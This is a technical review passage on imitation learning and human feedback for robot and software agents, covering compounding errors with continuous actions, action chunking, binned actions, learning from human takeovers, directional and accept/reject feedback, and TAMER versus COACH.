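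Both bounds depend on how often the policy takes exactly the same action as the teacher. A good policy nearly always does so when it chooses from a list of options, but almost never when actions are continuous, because a velocity of 0.501 is not an exact match for 0.500. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner sees n noiseless examples of a smooth function. The learner's average error can be as small as 1/n, yet it is wrong with probability 1 if only exact answers count. The error rate e is then 1, and a bound of T² is useless for a task whose total cost cannot exceed T.

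A natural way to measure error in continuous control is the distance between the policy's action and the teacher's. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow, even in a system where they seem certain to stay small. They assumed that the system is stable both without control and under the teacher's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. They also assumed that the teacher is deterministic and that its actions change smoothly with the situation.

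Their proof uses two systems that the demonstrations cannot tell apart. In each, the situation consists of two numbers, x and y, which the controls should bring to zero. For one choice of their parameter, the rules are:

| | Next x | Next y |
|---|---|---|
| Growing system | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.3x + 0.6y + v |
| Flipping system | −0.95x + 0.3y + u | 0.6y + v |

Both systems settle when the control inputs, u and v, are zero. The growing system settles because a positive x pushes y down, and y then pulls x back.

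The teacher knows which system it is in. In both, it includes −0.3y in u to cancel the influence of y on x. To correct x, it subtracts 1.2x in the growing system but adds 0.95x in the flipping one. But every demonstration in this part of the task starts with x = 0 and keeps it there, so the recordings from the two systems are identical and don't show how to correct x.

A smooth policy that copies the teacher will use u = −0.3y + ax, for some number a that the data don't determine. This removes the pull of y, which kept x under control in the growing system. Each step multiplies any error in x by 1.2 + a in the growing system and by a − 0.95 in the flipping one. The error shrinks in the growing system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the flipping system only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value of a works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, increases the size of the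 error by 7.5% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 grows to about 1.4 after 100 steps.

The first small error comes from another part of the task, where the teacher's action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. The teacher lands exactly on x = 0 and the learner lands slightly off. Doing nothing from then on would be safe, but it wouldn't be imitating the teacher.

From this construction, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for any learning method that produces a smooth deterministic policy, there is a stable system in their family on which the policy's error in operation is at least about 1.05^T times the error a learner could achieve on the demonstrations, where T is the number of steps, until the error in operation reaches a ceiling. The factor is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise to the policy's action in every situation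 does not help. If the system may be unstable without the teacher, the factor becomes 2^T and the bound applies to every kind of policy.

They also trained policies on a stable system of this kind. Ordinary behaviour cloning did worse than sending random commands, since the system settles when left alone. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in operation rose. An engineer who tracked only the held-out error would have kept training a policy that was getting worse.

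Errors don't always grow exponentially with continuous actions, because the bound concerns the hardest systems and many real ones are easier. Foster and colleagues used behavior cloning on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and an Atari game with discrete ones, and the loss didn't grow with the length of the attempt in either. The two-system example also depends on a teacher so consistent that x never leaves zero.

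### Predicting several actions at once

A policy can avoid the bound by reacting less often. In action chunking, it predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries them all out before the next observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2026) that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy.

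Suppose that each time the policy reacts to a new observation, it multiplies any existing error by 1.5, and that the system then shrinks the error by a tenth per step. A policy that reacts at every step multiplies the error by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 each time, so the error grows exponentially. If the policy reacts only at every fifth step, it multiplies the error by 1.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.89 per chunk, so the error shrinks. For the error to shrink, the chunk must be longer than log(1.5) / log(1/0.9) ≈ 3.8 steps. Zhang and colleagues derived a condition of this form, but replaced 1.5 with a number that depends on how sensitively the policy and the system respond to changes. The minimum chunk length grows only with the logarithm of that number, so fairly short chunks are enough. The total error is then at most the error on the demonstrations times a constant that doesn't depend on T.

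The policy has to carry out the chunk, because if it predicts ten actions and uses only the first, it still reacts at every step. In a simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that carrying out somewhat longer chunks raised success sharply, while the number of actions the policy predicted mattered much less. The system must also be stable by itself. Robot arms often meet this condition because the policy sends a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. Chunking also delays reactions to new observations. With a chunk of ten commands, the drone in the forest would fly 1.5 metres before the policy uses a new observation.

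Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether the uninterrupted sequence is what helps. They trained policies on human demonstrations and compared chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. They also tried drawing the delay at random at each step. The success rates were:

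| | Latest observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 simulated tasks (Libero-90) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay did better than chunking on the first benchmark but much worse at hanging up the tool. A random delay came close to chunking or beat it on both. Lazzati and colleagues explain this by noting that a policy that predicts chunks learns to forecast each action from many different moments, so using a mixture of those forecasts works like averaging the predictions of several policies.

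They argue that old observations help partly because an earlier situation has had less time to drift away from the demonstrations, so it is more familiar to the policy. They proved that, in systems that pass errors on without shrinking them, acting on an observation k steps old lowers the worst-case growth from 2^T to (k + 1)^(T/k), and that chunks of k steps do no better. For T = 100 and k = 10, this reduces a factor of about 10³⁰ to one of about 10¹⁰, which is still far too large to be reassuring. Zhang and colleagues could remove the growth entirely because they assumed that errors die out.

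The other reason is that human actions depend on the past. Across Libero-90, the observation from ten steps earlier predicted a demonstrator's action better than the current one did. In one task, people reached for a drawer handle and then paused before pulling. The current image can't show how much of the pause is left, but an older image of the arm still approaching helps show when the pause began. This explains only part of chunking's benefit, because chunking also helped on tasks where the current observation predicted people's actions just as well as the earlier one.

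### Diffusion policies and more varied demonstrations

A policy can also escape the lower bound by acting at random in the right way. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler, unstable system that multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, and the learner doesn't know which. A smooth deterministic policy adds some fixed multiple of x, and whatever the multiple, the error grows in one of the two cases. A policy that instead tosses a coin at each step to add either 1.1x or −1.1x has an even chance of cancelling the error each time, in both cases. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is about one in a thousand, but an error that does remain is very large.

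Here the amount of randomness depends on the situation, unlike noise added equally everywhere. Diffusion policies can produce this kind of randomness, and they did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on Simchowitz and colleagues' test system. Combining them with chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. But Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of random policies, the error in operation still falls more slowly with extra data than the error on the demonstrations.

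Randomness also probably doesn't explain why diffusion and flow policies work well on real tasks. Pan and colleagues built a policy that refines its action in two steps and uses no randomness when it runs, and it roughly matched flow policies. They concluded that the benefit comes from refining an action in stages, with noise added during training and a training target at each stage. Their policy would count as deterministic in Simchowitz and colleagues' theory, so the theory and the benchmarks support diffusion policies for different reasons.

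When a system is unstable without its controller, the demonstrations have to change, because neither chunking nor a cleverer policy is enough. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple way to change them. While the expert is in control, the software adds a small random disturbance to some of the commands before carrying them out, but records the command the expert intended. The expert then has to correct the resulting errors, so the data include recoveries from small errors in many directions. In the two-system example, demonstrations with x slightly off zero would show whether to subtract 1.2x or add 0.95x.

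In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, one round of demonstrations with added disturbances is enough to prevent error from growing exponentially, so engineers don't need to run the learner and label what it does, as DAgger requires. The result holds if the expert can recover from the disturbances and both the expert's actions and the system respond smoothly. The engineers also keep some undisturbed demonstrations in the training data. On two simulated running robots, simple random disturbances worked about as well as DAgger or better.

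Human demonstrators may not meet the first of these requirements. Random disturbances might make them overcorrect, as Kelly and colleagues suspected of drivers who shared control with the software, and the agent would then learn a bad recovery from the recordings. The kind of variety also matters. Disturbing one pilot's flight past the left of the tree shows how to get back on course, but adding a second pilot who passes on the right brings back the averaging problem.

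### Should engineers divide continuous actions into bins?

Designers can seek the better guarantees of discrete actions by dividing each continuous action into bins and letting the policy choose one. Many robot policies built on language models already do this, since such models produce discrete symbols. The policy can then match the teacher's bin exactly, but it carries out a rounded version of the teacher's action, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can grow exponentially.

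Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when it doesn't. For a teacher who acts partly at random, and leaving out constants, they proved that

reward lost ≲ T × √(log(N/δ) / n) + T² × ε

where ε is the average rounding error. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with finer bins. The formula requires disturbances to die out when the teacher is in control. It also requires a small change in the situation to produce only a small change in the probability of each bin. A policy with this property behaves almost the same slightly off course as it does on course, so a small error seldom changes what it does next.

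A deterministic teacher breaks the smoothness condition. If the velocity it chooses rises from 0.499 to 0.501 across the edge of a bin, the binned action jumps to the next option with certainty. Cao and Xie therefore relaxed the condition to ignore jumps of a few bin widths. Evenly spaced bins, like any others that keep the rounding error small for every possible action, satisfy the relaxed condition if the teacher's action doesn't change too quickly with the situation.

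Software can also learn its own set of representative actions by minimising the average rounding error on the demonstrations. Such a set may represent common actions well but rare ones poorly. Cao and Xie constructed a stable system in which the average rounding error is tiny, yet a policy that uses the learned set loses a fixed share of the total reward, even if it copies the teacher's binned actions exactly.

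Their analysis also weakens the case for bins themselves. They proved that a continuous policy also avoids exponential growth if it is random in the same gradual way and the system is stable. The reward lost is then at most proportional to T times the total copying error on the demonstrations. The protection comes from combining a stable system with a policy that doesn't react sharply to small errors. Bins are one way to get such a policy, but they add a rounding error that more data can't remove.

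### How binned actions perform on robots

Engineers might still expect bins to be too coarse for delicate work. Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, tested this by training policies that differed in how they output actions. Some predicted continuous values, and others chose from 512 evenly spaced bins for each coordinate. Each type came in a version that predicts a chunk in one pass and a version that refines it over several. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, they succeeded at these rates:

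| | Continuous | Binned | Binned, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 38.8% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Several passes | 52.7% | 52.3% | 53.9% |

Guidance makes a policy more decisive by exaggerating the difference between two predictions, one made with the camera images and instructions and one made without them. Yi and colleagues conclude that binned actions match or beat continuous ones. This holds with several passes, but in a single pass on RoboCasa, the binned policy beat the continuous one only with guidance.

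Binned and continuous policies predicted held-out actions with similar accuracy, and small differences in that accuracy did not correspond to differences in success, so the coarseness of the bins was not the problem. Binned policies also reproduced quick changes of movement better than one-pass continuous policies, which smoothed them out.

The one-pass binned policy can combine parts of incompatible manoeuvres because it chooses each number in a chunk separately. Suppose the policy predicts ten commands at once and gives left and right an equal chance in each. If it draws them independently, the chance that all ten agree is 2 × (½)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Otherwise, the drone will turn left for part of the chunk and right for the rest. Yi and colleagues' policy takes the most probable bin each time instead of drawing at random, but it can still switch sides partway through if the most probable bin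 changes from one side to the other. The same thing can happen within one command, when the policy takes its forward speed from one manoeuvre and its sideways speed from another. The combination may be wrong even if every individual probability is correct. This resembles the averaging problem with squared error, except that the policy takes some numbers from each plan instead of averaging the two.

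Choosing from a list therefore solves the problem of the tree only if the policy makes one choice or coordinates several. Refining the choices over several passes coordinates them, because each pass takes the current draft as input and can revise the parts that don't fit. This cut the number of inconsistent combinations per chunk by a factor of about five. Predicting the steps in order, each based on the earlier ones, also helped, raising success without guidance from 27.1% to 42.8%.

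More elaborate ways of dividing up the actions did not beat the best results from evenly spaced bins, which agrees with Cao and Xie's preference for even spacing. One possible reason is that the networks learn on their own which bins are adjacent. In the refining policy, the internal representation of every bin that Yi and colleagues examined was most similar to that of a direct neighbour.

### What binning loses

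Small rounding errors can still discard something important, because equally large changes in an action can have very different effects. A tiny difference in a command can send a drone or a balancing robot in a different direction, while two quite different arm movements may push a box to the same place. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Preserving Action Quantization*, proved that the reward an agent can earn with a limited set of actions depends on how well those actions preserve the situations it can reach next. If B is the largest gap between what the agent can reach with all actions and with the limited set, then

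reward lost ≤ K × B / (1 − γ)

Here K depends on how sharply rewards change with the situation, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the gap is multiplied by 100, because the agent loses reward at every step from the options it lacks. The error from rounding actions is a good substitute for B only when similar actions lead to similar results and different actions lead to different results.

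Sun and colleagues therefore grouped the demonstrations by their outcomes instead of by the commands people gave. From ten minutes of undirected human demonstrations, their software extracted eight options for pushing objects around a table. The robot searched through sequences of these options to plan its pushes, and a second model turned each chosen outcome into motor commands. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with three real objects, although a failure rate of up to about 10% is still possible with so few trials, and the planning contributed to the result. Eight options are far fewer than the 512 values Yi and colleagues allowed for every coordinate, but they were enough because each led to a usefully different result.

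## How can a task be recast as choices that people can make?

A person giving feedback can make a simple choice and leave the continuous detail to software, just as Sun and colleagues' robot chose a push and left the motor commands to a second model. The person may choose whether to take over, which way an action should change, what to do next or whether to accept a suggestion. People can make these choices without judging how far to push a joystick, but the choices contain less information, so the software needs another source for the rest.

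### What it means when a supervisor does nothing

Someone supervising a robot decides at every moment whether to take over, but HG-DAgger ignores the moments when the person leaves the robot alone. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses those moments too. Its method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), assumes that whatever the robot does without intervention is good enough. When the person takes over, EIL treats the robot's actions just before as bad and the person's actions as a nearly optimal way to recover. It then trains a value function to separate good-enough actions from bad ones with a threshold. In a driving task, the policy learned to avoid collisions from scratch with about one minute of human control. The threshold limits what a policy can learn, because EIL does not distinguish an excellent action from one that the person merely tolerated.

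How much a supervisor's silence reveals depends on how much trouble it is to step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, modelled the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(G − c)

Here G is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ uses the normal distribution to convert G − c into the probability that the person intervenes. Suppose G = 2 because the robot is about to knock over a glass jar. If c = 1, the person takes over with a probability of 84%, so when they don't intervene, that is good evidence that nothing so bad is happening. If c = 3, the probability is only 16%, so not intervening is weak evidence.

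Korkmaz and Bıyık had ten people supervise a robot arm that was learning to put a block through a matching hole. The participants took over about 30–40% of the time, and the formula was better than an ordinary neural network at predicting when they would. In a separate test with a human supervisor, the policy reached an 80% success rate after four rounds of three attempts each.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

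Both methods also copy the person's actions, which is a problem if the person takes over late or steers badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation. RLIF instead gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids takeovers. The person's actions go into the training data as experience, but RLIF doesn't assume that they are correct.

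Reinforcement learning carries the penalty back to earlier steps. If the penalty is −1 and the algorithm discounts future rewards by 1% per step, a mistake made 20 steps before the penalty gets a value of −0.99²⁰ ≈ −0.82. The steps in between also get negative values, even if nothing could have prevented the takeover by then. To identify the mistake, the algorithm needs other attempts in which a different action at that point avoided a takeover.

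Luo and colleagues tested RLIF with simulated experts of varying skill. On a task where a two-legged robot learns to walk, with 100 as the score of a good reference policy, the results were:

| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers at bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 |

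With the weakest expert, the robot learned to walk well only if the expert took over when the robot chose bad actions, so the timing of the takeovers must have supplied most of the useful information. The simulated experts judged the robot with a separate value function, so their judgment could be much better than their own walking. They therefore resembled a person who can't do a task but can tell when it is going wrong.

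Luo and colleagues also proved a bound that expresses this advantage:

reward lost ≤ min(A, J) + δ × ε / (1 − γ)

A is how far the person's own performance falls short of the best possible, and J is the same shortfall for the standard they use to judge the robot. The person is likely to take over when an action is worse than their own by more than δ. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the person's actions or standard, and γ is the discount factor. The matching bound for DAgger has A in place of the minimum. If the best possible score is 100 and a person can score only 60 but judges by a standard worth 95, the first term is 5, compared with 40 for DAgger. The proof requires takeovers to depend on how bad the robot's current action is.

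### When people actually take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, for about 2,000 attempts in total. A separately trained value function estimated at each step how close the robot was to success. People tended to take over when progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. The robot's actions just before a takeover were hardly worse than at other times.

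In held-out test data, a rule that predicted a takeover whenever recent progress was too slow identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. Only 17.5% of the progress rule's predictions were right, compared with 11.4% for the action rule and 8.4% for random guesses. Slow progress therefore explains the timing of people's interventions better than the current action does, but much of that timing remains unexplained. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that people's decisions depend on the robot's earlier motion as well as its current situation. Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula uses only the current situation, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

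People's actions after taking over were often poor. By the value function's estimate, the robot would need 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal after a typical takeover action as after the best one. For actions in ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These findings support Luo and colleagues' decision not to treat takeover actions as correct.

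RLIF nevertheless failed when four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, with limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. HG-DAgger, which copies people's actions, learned something within those limits. Luo and colleagues had better results with RLIF when a human operator supervised a real robot. After about 20 minutes of training, the robot fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts. The timing of human takeovers can therefore be enough to learn from, but RLIF may need a more consistent supervisor or more practice than the four people's sessions allowed.

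Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus to the person's actions during a takeover, which encourages the robot to explore similar actions without copying them closely. With a simple bonus, the algorithm would learn to value getting stuck, because that leads to a takeover, which brings the bonus. Q-OIL therefore estimates the value of later steps from the task's reward alone. A two-armed robot trained this way put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of its 30 test attempts. A rival method that combined reinforcement learning with copying never succeeded. Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL needs a separate signal that the task has succeeded.

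Software can also copy people more closely where they are consistent. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that people who taught a robot to hang up a decorative knot picked it up in much the same way each time, but varied more where the task needed precision. The paper's method keeps the robot's actions within a fixed number of standard deviations of the average human action. If that number is 2, the robot must stay within 2 millimetres of the average where the standard deviation is 1 millimetre, but can go up to 10 millimetres away where it is 5. This at least halved the time needed to reach 90% success, compared with a leading method that treats all situations alike. The method doesn't protect against errors that people share, because it treats consistent actions as reliable.

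### Late takeovers

People differ in how long they wait before taking over. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices stepped in significantly earlier than people with more experience, who waited until the robot was closer to failing. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), Zhu, Meger and Dudek noticed that their supervisor sometimes reacted too slowly and sometimes waited to see whether the agent would recover. An agent can learn how to escape danger from a late takeover, but not how to avoid it.

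Zhu and colleagues asked the supervisor to report roughly how much error they had tolerated before taking over, and used the answers to compare stretches of driving. If the supervisor took over on one stretch with a tolerance of 5, the accumulated error there was more than 5. If they left the car alone on another stretch with a tolerance of 3, the error there was at most 3, so the first stretch was worse. With a takeover at 3 and no takeover at 5, either stretch could be worse. A network learns from these comparisons how bad each action is, and the policy then avoids bad actions even where nobody has demonstrated an alternative. This reduced crashes in simulation.

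Another remedy is to help the person foresee crashes. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) showed the person the path that a simulated car would follow over the next second if it kept doing the same thing. The person took over if the path led to a crash. Training then relied on the assumption that they would also prefer their action to the car's in the next four situations on the predicted path. After 10,000 training steps, of which the person controlled 2,900, the car succeeded on 76% of test drives. The best earlier method succeeded on 46% and EIL on 1%, so EIL's early success did not carry over to heavy traffic.

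When a computed driver supplied the corrections, extending each one to predicted situations raised success from 42% to 81%, so most of the gain probably comes from this extension. The result does not show how much the drawing helps people. Extending corrections much further along the path reduced success, because the correct action may change within a second.

### Which way, but not how far

A person who can't say exactly what an agent should have done may still know which way its action was wrong. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of feedback to teach a four-legged robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The robot proposed a direction of travel, and the labeller chose whether it was right or should turn clockwise or counterclockwise. The robot's existing walking controller moved its legs.

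A network learns to predict a small correction in the direction the labeller chose. The software adds this correction to the proposed action, feeds the result back into the network and repeats until the corrections become negligible. If each correction is 20° and the proposed direction is 60° too far counterclockwise, three corrections are enough. Labellers don't have to say how far to turn, because their labels switch from clockwise to counterclockwise as the proposal crosses the right direction, and the network's prediction passes through zero there. Two opposite corrections cancel and correctly leave the action unchanged, unlike the two opposite commands whose average sent the drone into a tree.

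Schiavi and colleagues had a program supply the labels for most of their comparisons. In the navigation task, guiding the robot's exploration took 350 to 500 directional labels, almost ten times as many good-or-bad labels, or only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. In a simulated billiards game, directional labels worked about as well as the same number of demonstrated shots. A directional label is therefore much more informative than a good-or-bad label, though sometimes less informative than a demonstration.

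Schiavi and colleagues then gave 500 labels themselves in less than 40 minutes, or under five seconds per label. A real robot using the resulting policy got through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes, though they report no success rate.

Three options are enough for a single angle, which can go up, go down or stay the same. An arm with seven joints has 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of these options, so a person can only give it useful directions if software first reduces its motion to a few quantities, such as the position of its hand.

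### Naming the next step

Words can specify a change that involves many joints at once. Schiavi and colleagues mention an earlier system that responds to phrases such as "tilt your hand more to the left", though its policy needed special training to understand them. A person can also name a whole subtask. *Assistron* (2026) describes an experiment that had people use a robot to rearrange objects to match a layout the robot did not know. They gave spoken instructions and joystick commands, and a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands, generated the rest of the motion. People spent half as much time actively controlling the robot as they did with a joystick alone. The experiment measured help during the task, so it doesn't show how well a robot could learn from the instructions afterwards.

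Choosing subtasks takes very little information. Someone who picks one of eight subtasks six times supplies 18 bits, three per choice, while the robot arm may receive thousands of commands. A waypoint, a place the robot should reach next, is more precise. Choosing one to the nearest centimetre on a table one metre square takes about 13 bits. Neither kind of choice specifies the route, the speed or the strength of the grip. If the robot has to go around a glass, the person must add another waypoint or trust the software to avoid it.

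### Computer tasks as a short list of operations

On a computer, a click is already a kind of waypoint, since where the mouse ends up usually matters more than its path. In *OPENCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected recordings of people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, such as inserting a table into a slide. One task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard signals. The researchers' software reduced these to twelve kinds of operation, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and ending the task. It kept only the start and end of each mouse movement, added up the turns of the scroll wheel and joined consecutive key presses into text. This brought the average task down to 18.6 steps.

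The software must also pair each click with a screenshot. Just before a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a policy trained on that screenshot could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move.

An operation such as clicking can be chosen from a short list, but its details have many more possible values. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million places to click, so specifying one takes about 21 bits. If the target is a button of 100 by 40 pixels, any of 4,000 places will work, and the choice takes only about 9 bits. Leaving out the mouse's path doesn't affect a button click, but it would ruin a freehand drawing.

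The recordings also leave out why people did what they did. A model trained only on screenshots and actions completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. Wang and colleagues then used a language model to write out the reasoning behind each step for the training data. Their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the benchmark, although its size and other changes to the training also helped. Because the reasoning was reconstructed afterward, it may differ from what the person was thinking.

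Earlier projects asked for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues kept those that contained mistakes. A language model compares the screen before and after each step and marks steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The policy does not train on the marked steps, but it does train on the ones that follow, including recoveries from mistakes. If someone opens the wrong menu and then closes it, the policy learns to close the menu but not to open it. However, the policy also trains on any mistakes that the language model misses.

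### Accepting or rejecting a suggestion

A person can also teach an agent without specifying any action. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignore it and carry on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these responses into rewards. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has an expected reward of

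0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than silence only if p is above 25%. At p = 0.4 the expected reward is +0.15, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.15. Engineers can set any other threshold t by making the reward 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Without a penalty for rejection, the model would do best by always suggesting something. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

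The training method needs responses to the current model's suggestions, so the company releases a new version and collects data on it within about two hours. The company reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions should stay about the same. If programmers used to accept 30 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49.

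These figures measure how often people accept suggestions, not how often the code is correct. A rejection might mean the code was wrong, the suggestion came at a bad moment, or the programmer kept typing without reading it. When the model shows nothing, the company doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a suggestion. Each acceptance or rejection carries little information, but Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, far more than any group of paid labellers could.

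### What a short list leaves out

A list of options may not include the right one. Suppose a drone should stop in front of a tree, but the labeller can only tell it to pass on the left or the right. The labeller has to give a wrong answer or none. Software that doesn't account for the missing option will then infer the wrong preference from the answer, as with Jeon and colleagues' joystick. Wang and colleagues' list reduces this problem by letting the person wait or end the task as a failure.

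Restricting the available choices can limit how much corrections improve an agent's performance. Schiavi and colleagues tested a robot in a simulated building unlike those it had trained in, where it reached the goal 68% of the time. A program that knew the best route raised this to only 73% when it could change the robot's direction by at most 60°, but to 93% with no such limit. Corrections learned from directional labels did not improve success, which was 65% with the limit and 61% without it. Removing the limit also raised collisions from 8% to 21%. The limit ruled out turns that the robot needed, but the learned corrections were too unreliable to use without it.

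People can give simple feedback without limiting the agent to coarse actions. In *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022) used good-or-bad feedback and a task reward to train a simulated robot with continuous actions. They compared their method with an older one, for which they had to divide the robot's actions into a fixed set. The older method eventually fell behind, even with a perfect simulated teacher judging every action, and they attribute this to its limited precision.

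The continuous detail must still come from another source, often earlier demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues' two-armed robot began with a pretrained model that they had trained further on 25 human demonstrations of each task. Korkmaz and Bıyık's arm started from 120 demonstrations. In both cases, someone had to guide the robot through the whole movement many times before a supervisor could improve it by deciding when to step in.

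## Should people score behaviour or compare it?

People can judge an agent's attempt without controlling the agent themselves, either by scoring it or by choosing the better of two attempts. A score can show that an attempt was bad, but its meaning depends on how strict the person is and how well the agent usually performs. A comparison removes much of that variation, but it doesn't show whether either attempt was good or how much better the chosen one was.

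### What "good" means

Suppose a drone approaching a tree can fly straight on, swerve clumsily or turn cleanly, and these actions have long-run values of 0, 6 and 10. A labeller watches and presses one key for "good" and another for "bad".

*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes how TAMER turns these key presses into a measure of each action's long-run worth. The software spreads each key press over the agent's most recent actions, because people react late. A model then learns to predict the feedback for every action in every situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. The agent doesn't count feedback it expects later, so the labeller has to consider an action's consequences when judging it. If people gave feedback this way, the clumsy swerve would get the same score throughout training.

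COACH, which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, treats the feedback as relative to what the agent usually does. Subtracting the value of the usual action from the values above therefore gives the feedback that each action deserves:

| What the drone usually does | Straight on | Clumsy swerve | Clean turn |
|---|---|---|---|
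| Flies straight on | 0 | +6 | +10 |
| Swerves clumsily | −6 | 0 | +4 |
| Turns cleanly | −10 | −4 | 0 |

COACH needs no model of the labeller. Praise makes the recent actions more probable, criticism makes them less probable, and silence changes nothing.

To test whether people judge this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without stepping on green squares. The dog's first two trips were both bad, both mediocre or both good, depending on the group. Its third trip was mediocre for everyone. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step of the third trip +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been mediocre and −10.8 if it had been good.

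This contradicts TAMER's assumption that an action gets the same feedback whatever the agent did before. It doesn't fit COACH exactly either, because under COACH a mediocre dog that carries on as usual should get feedback of about zero. People may have punished the lack of progress, or judged the dog against the best route, which they had seen before training began.

A wrong assumption about what a reward means can make an agent forget what it has learned. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one reward, it drove forward. Suppose the rapid rewards had added up to 4 for staying and the robot had learned a value of 2 for driving. TAMER treats the single reward of 1 as evidence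 that staying is worth only 1, so its estimate for staying can drop below the 2 for driving. With COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only three with TAMER. The trainer was one of the researchers and used teaching strategies that suit COACH, so the result shows what COACH can do with a skilled trainer, but not how the two methods compare when ordinary users do the training.

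### Trainers who mostly praise

People also tend to praise more than they criticise. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game, and their trainers still mostly praised them.

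This generosity causes trouble if an algorithm treats feedback as ordinary reward and adds it up over time. Suppose a drone that circles in front of a tree receives an average reward of 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. Reaching the goal ends the attempt and therefore the praise, so finishing would have to bring a reward of about 50 to be worthwhile. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. With a discount factor of 0, the drone considers only the next piece of feedback, so a reward of 1 for finishing is enough.

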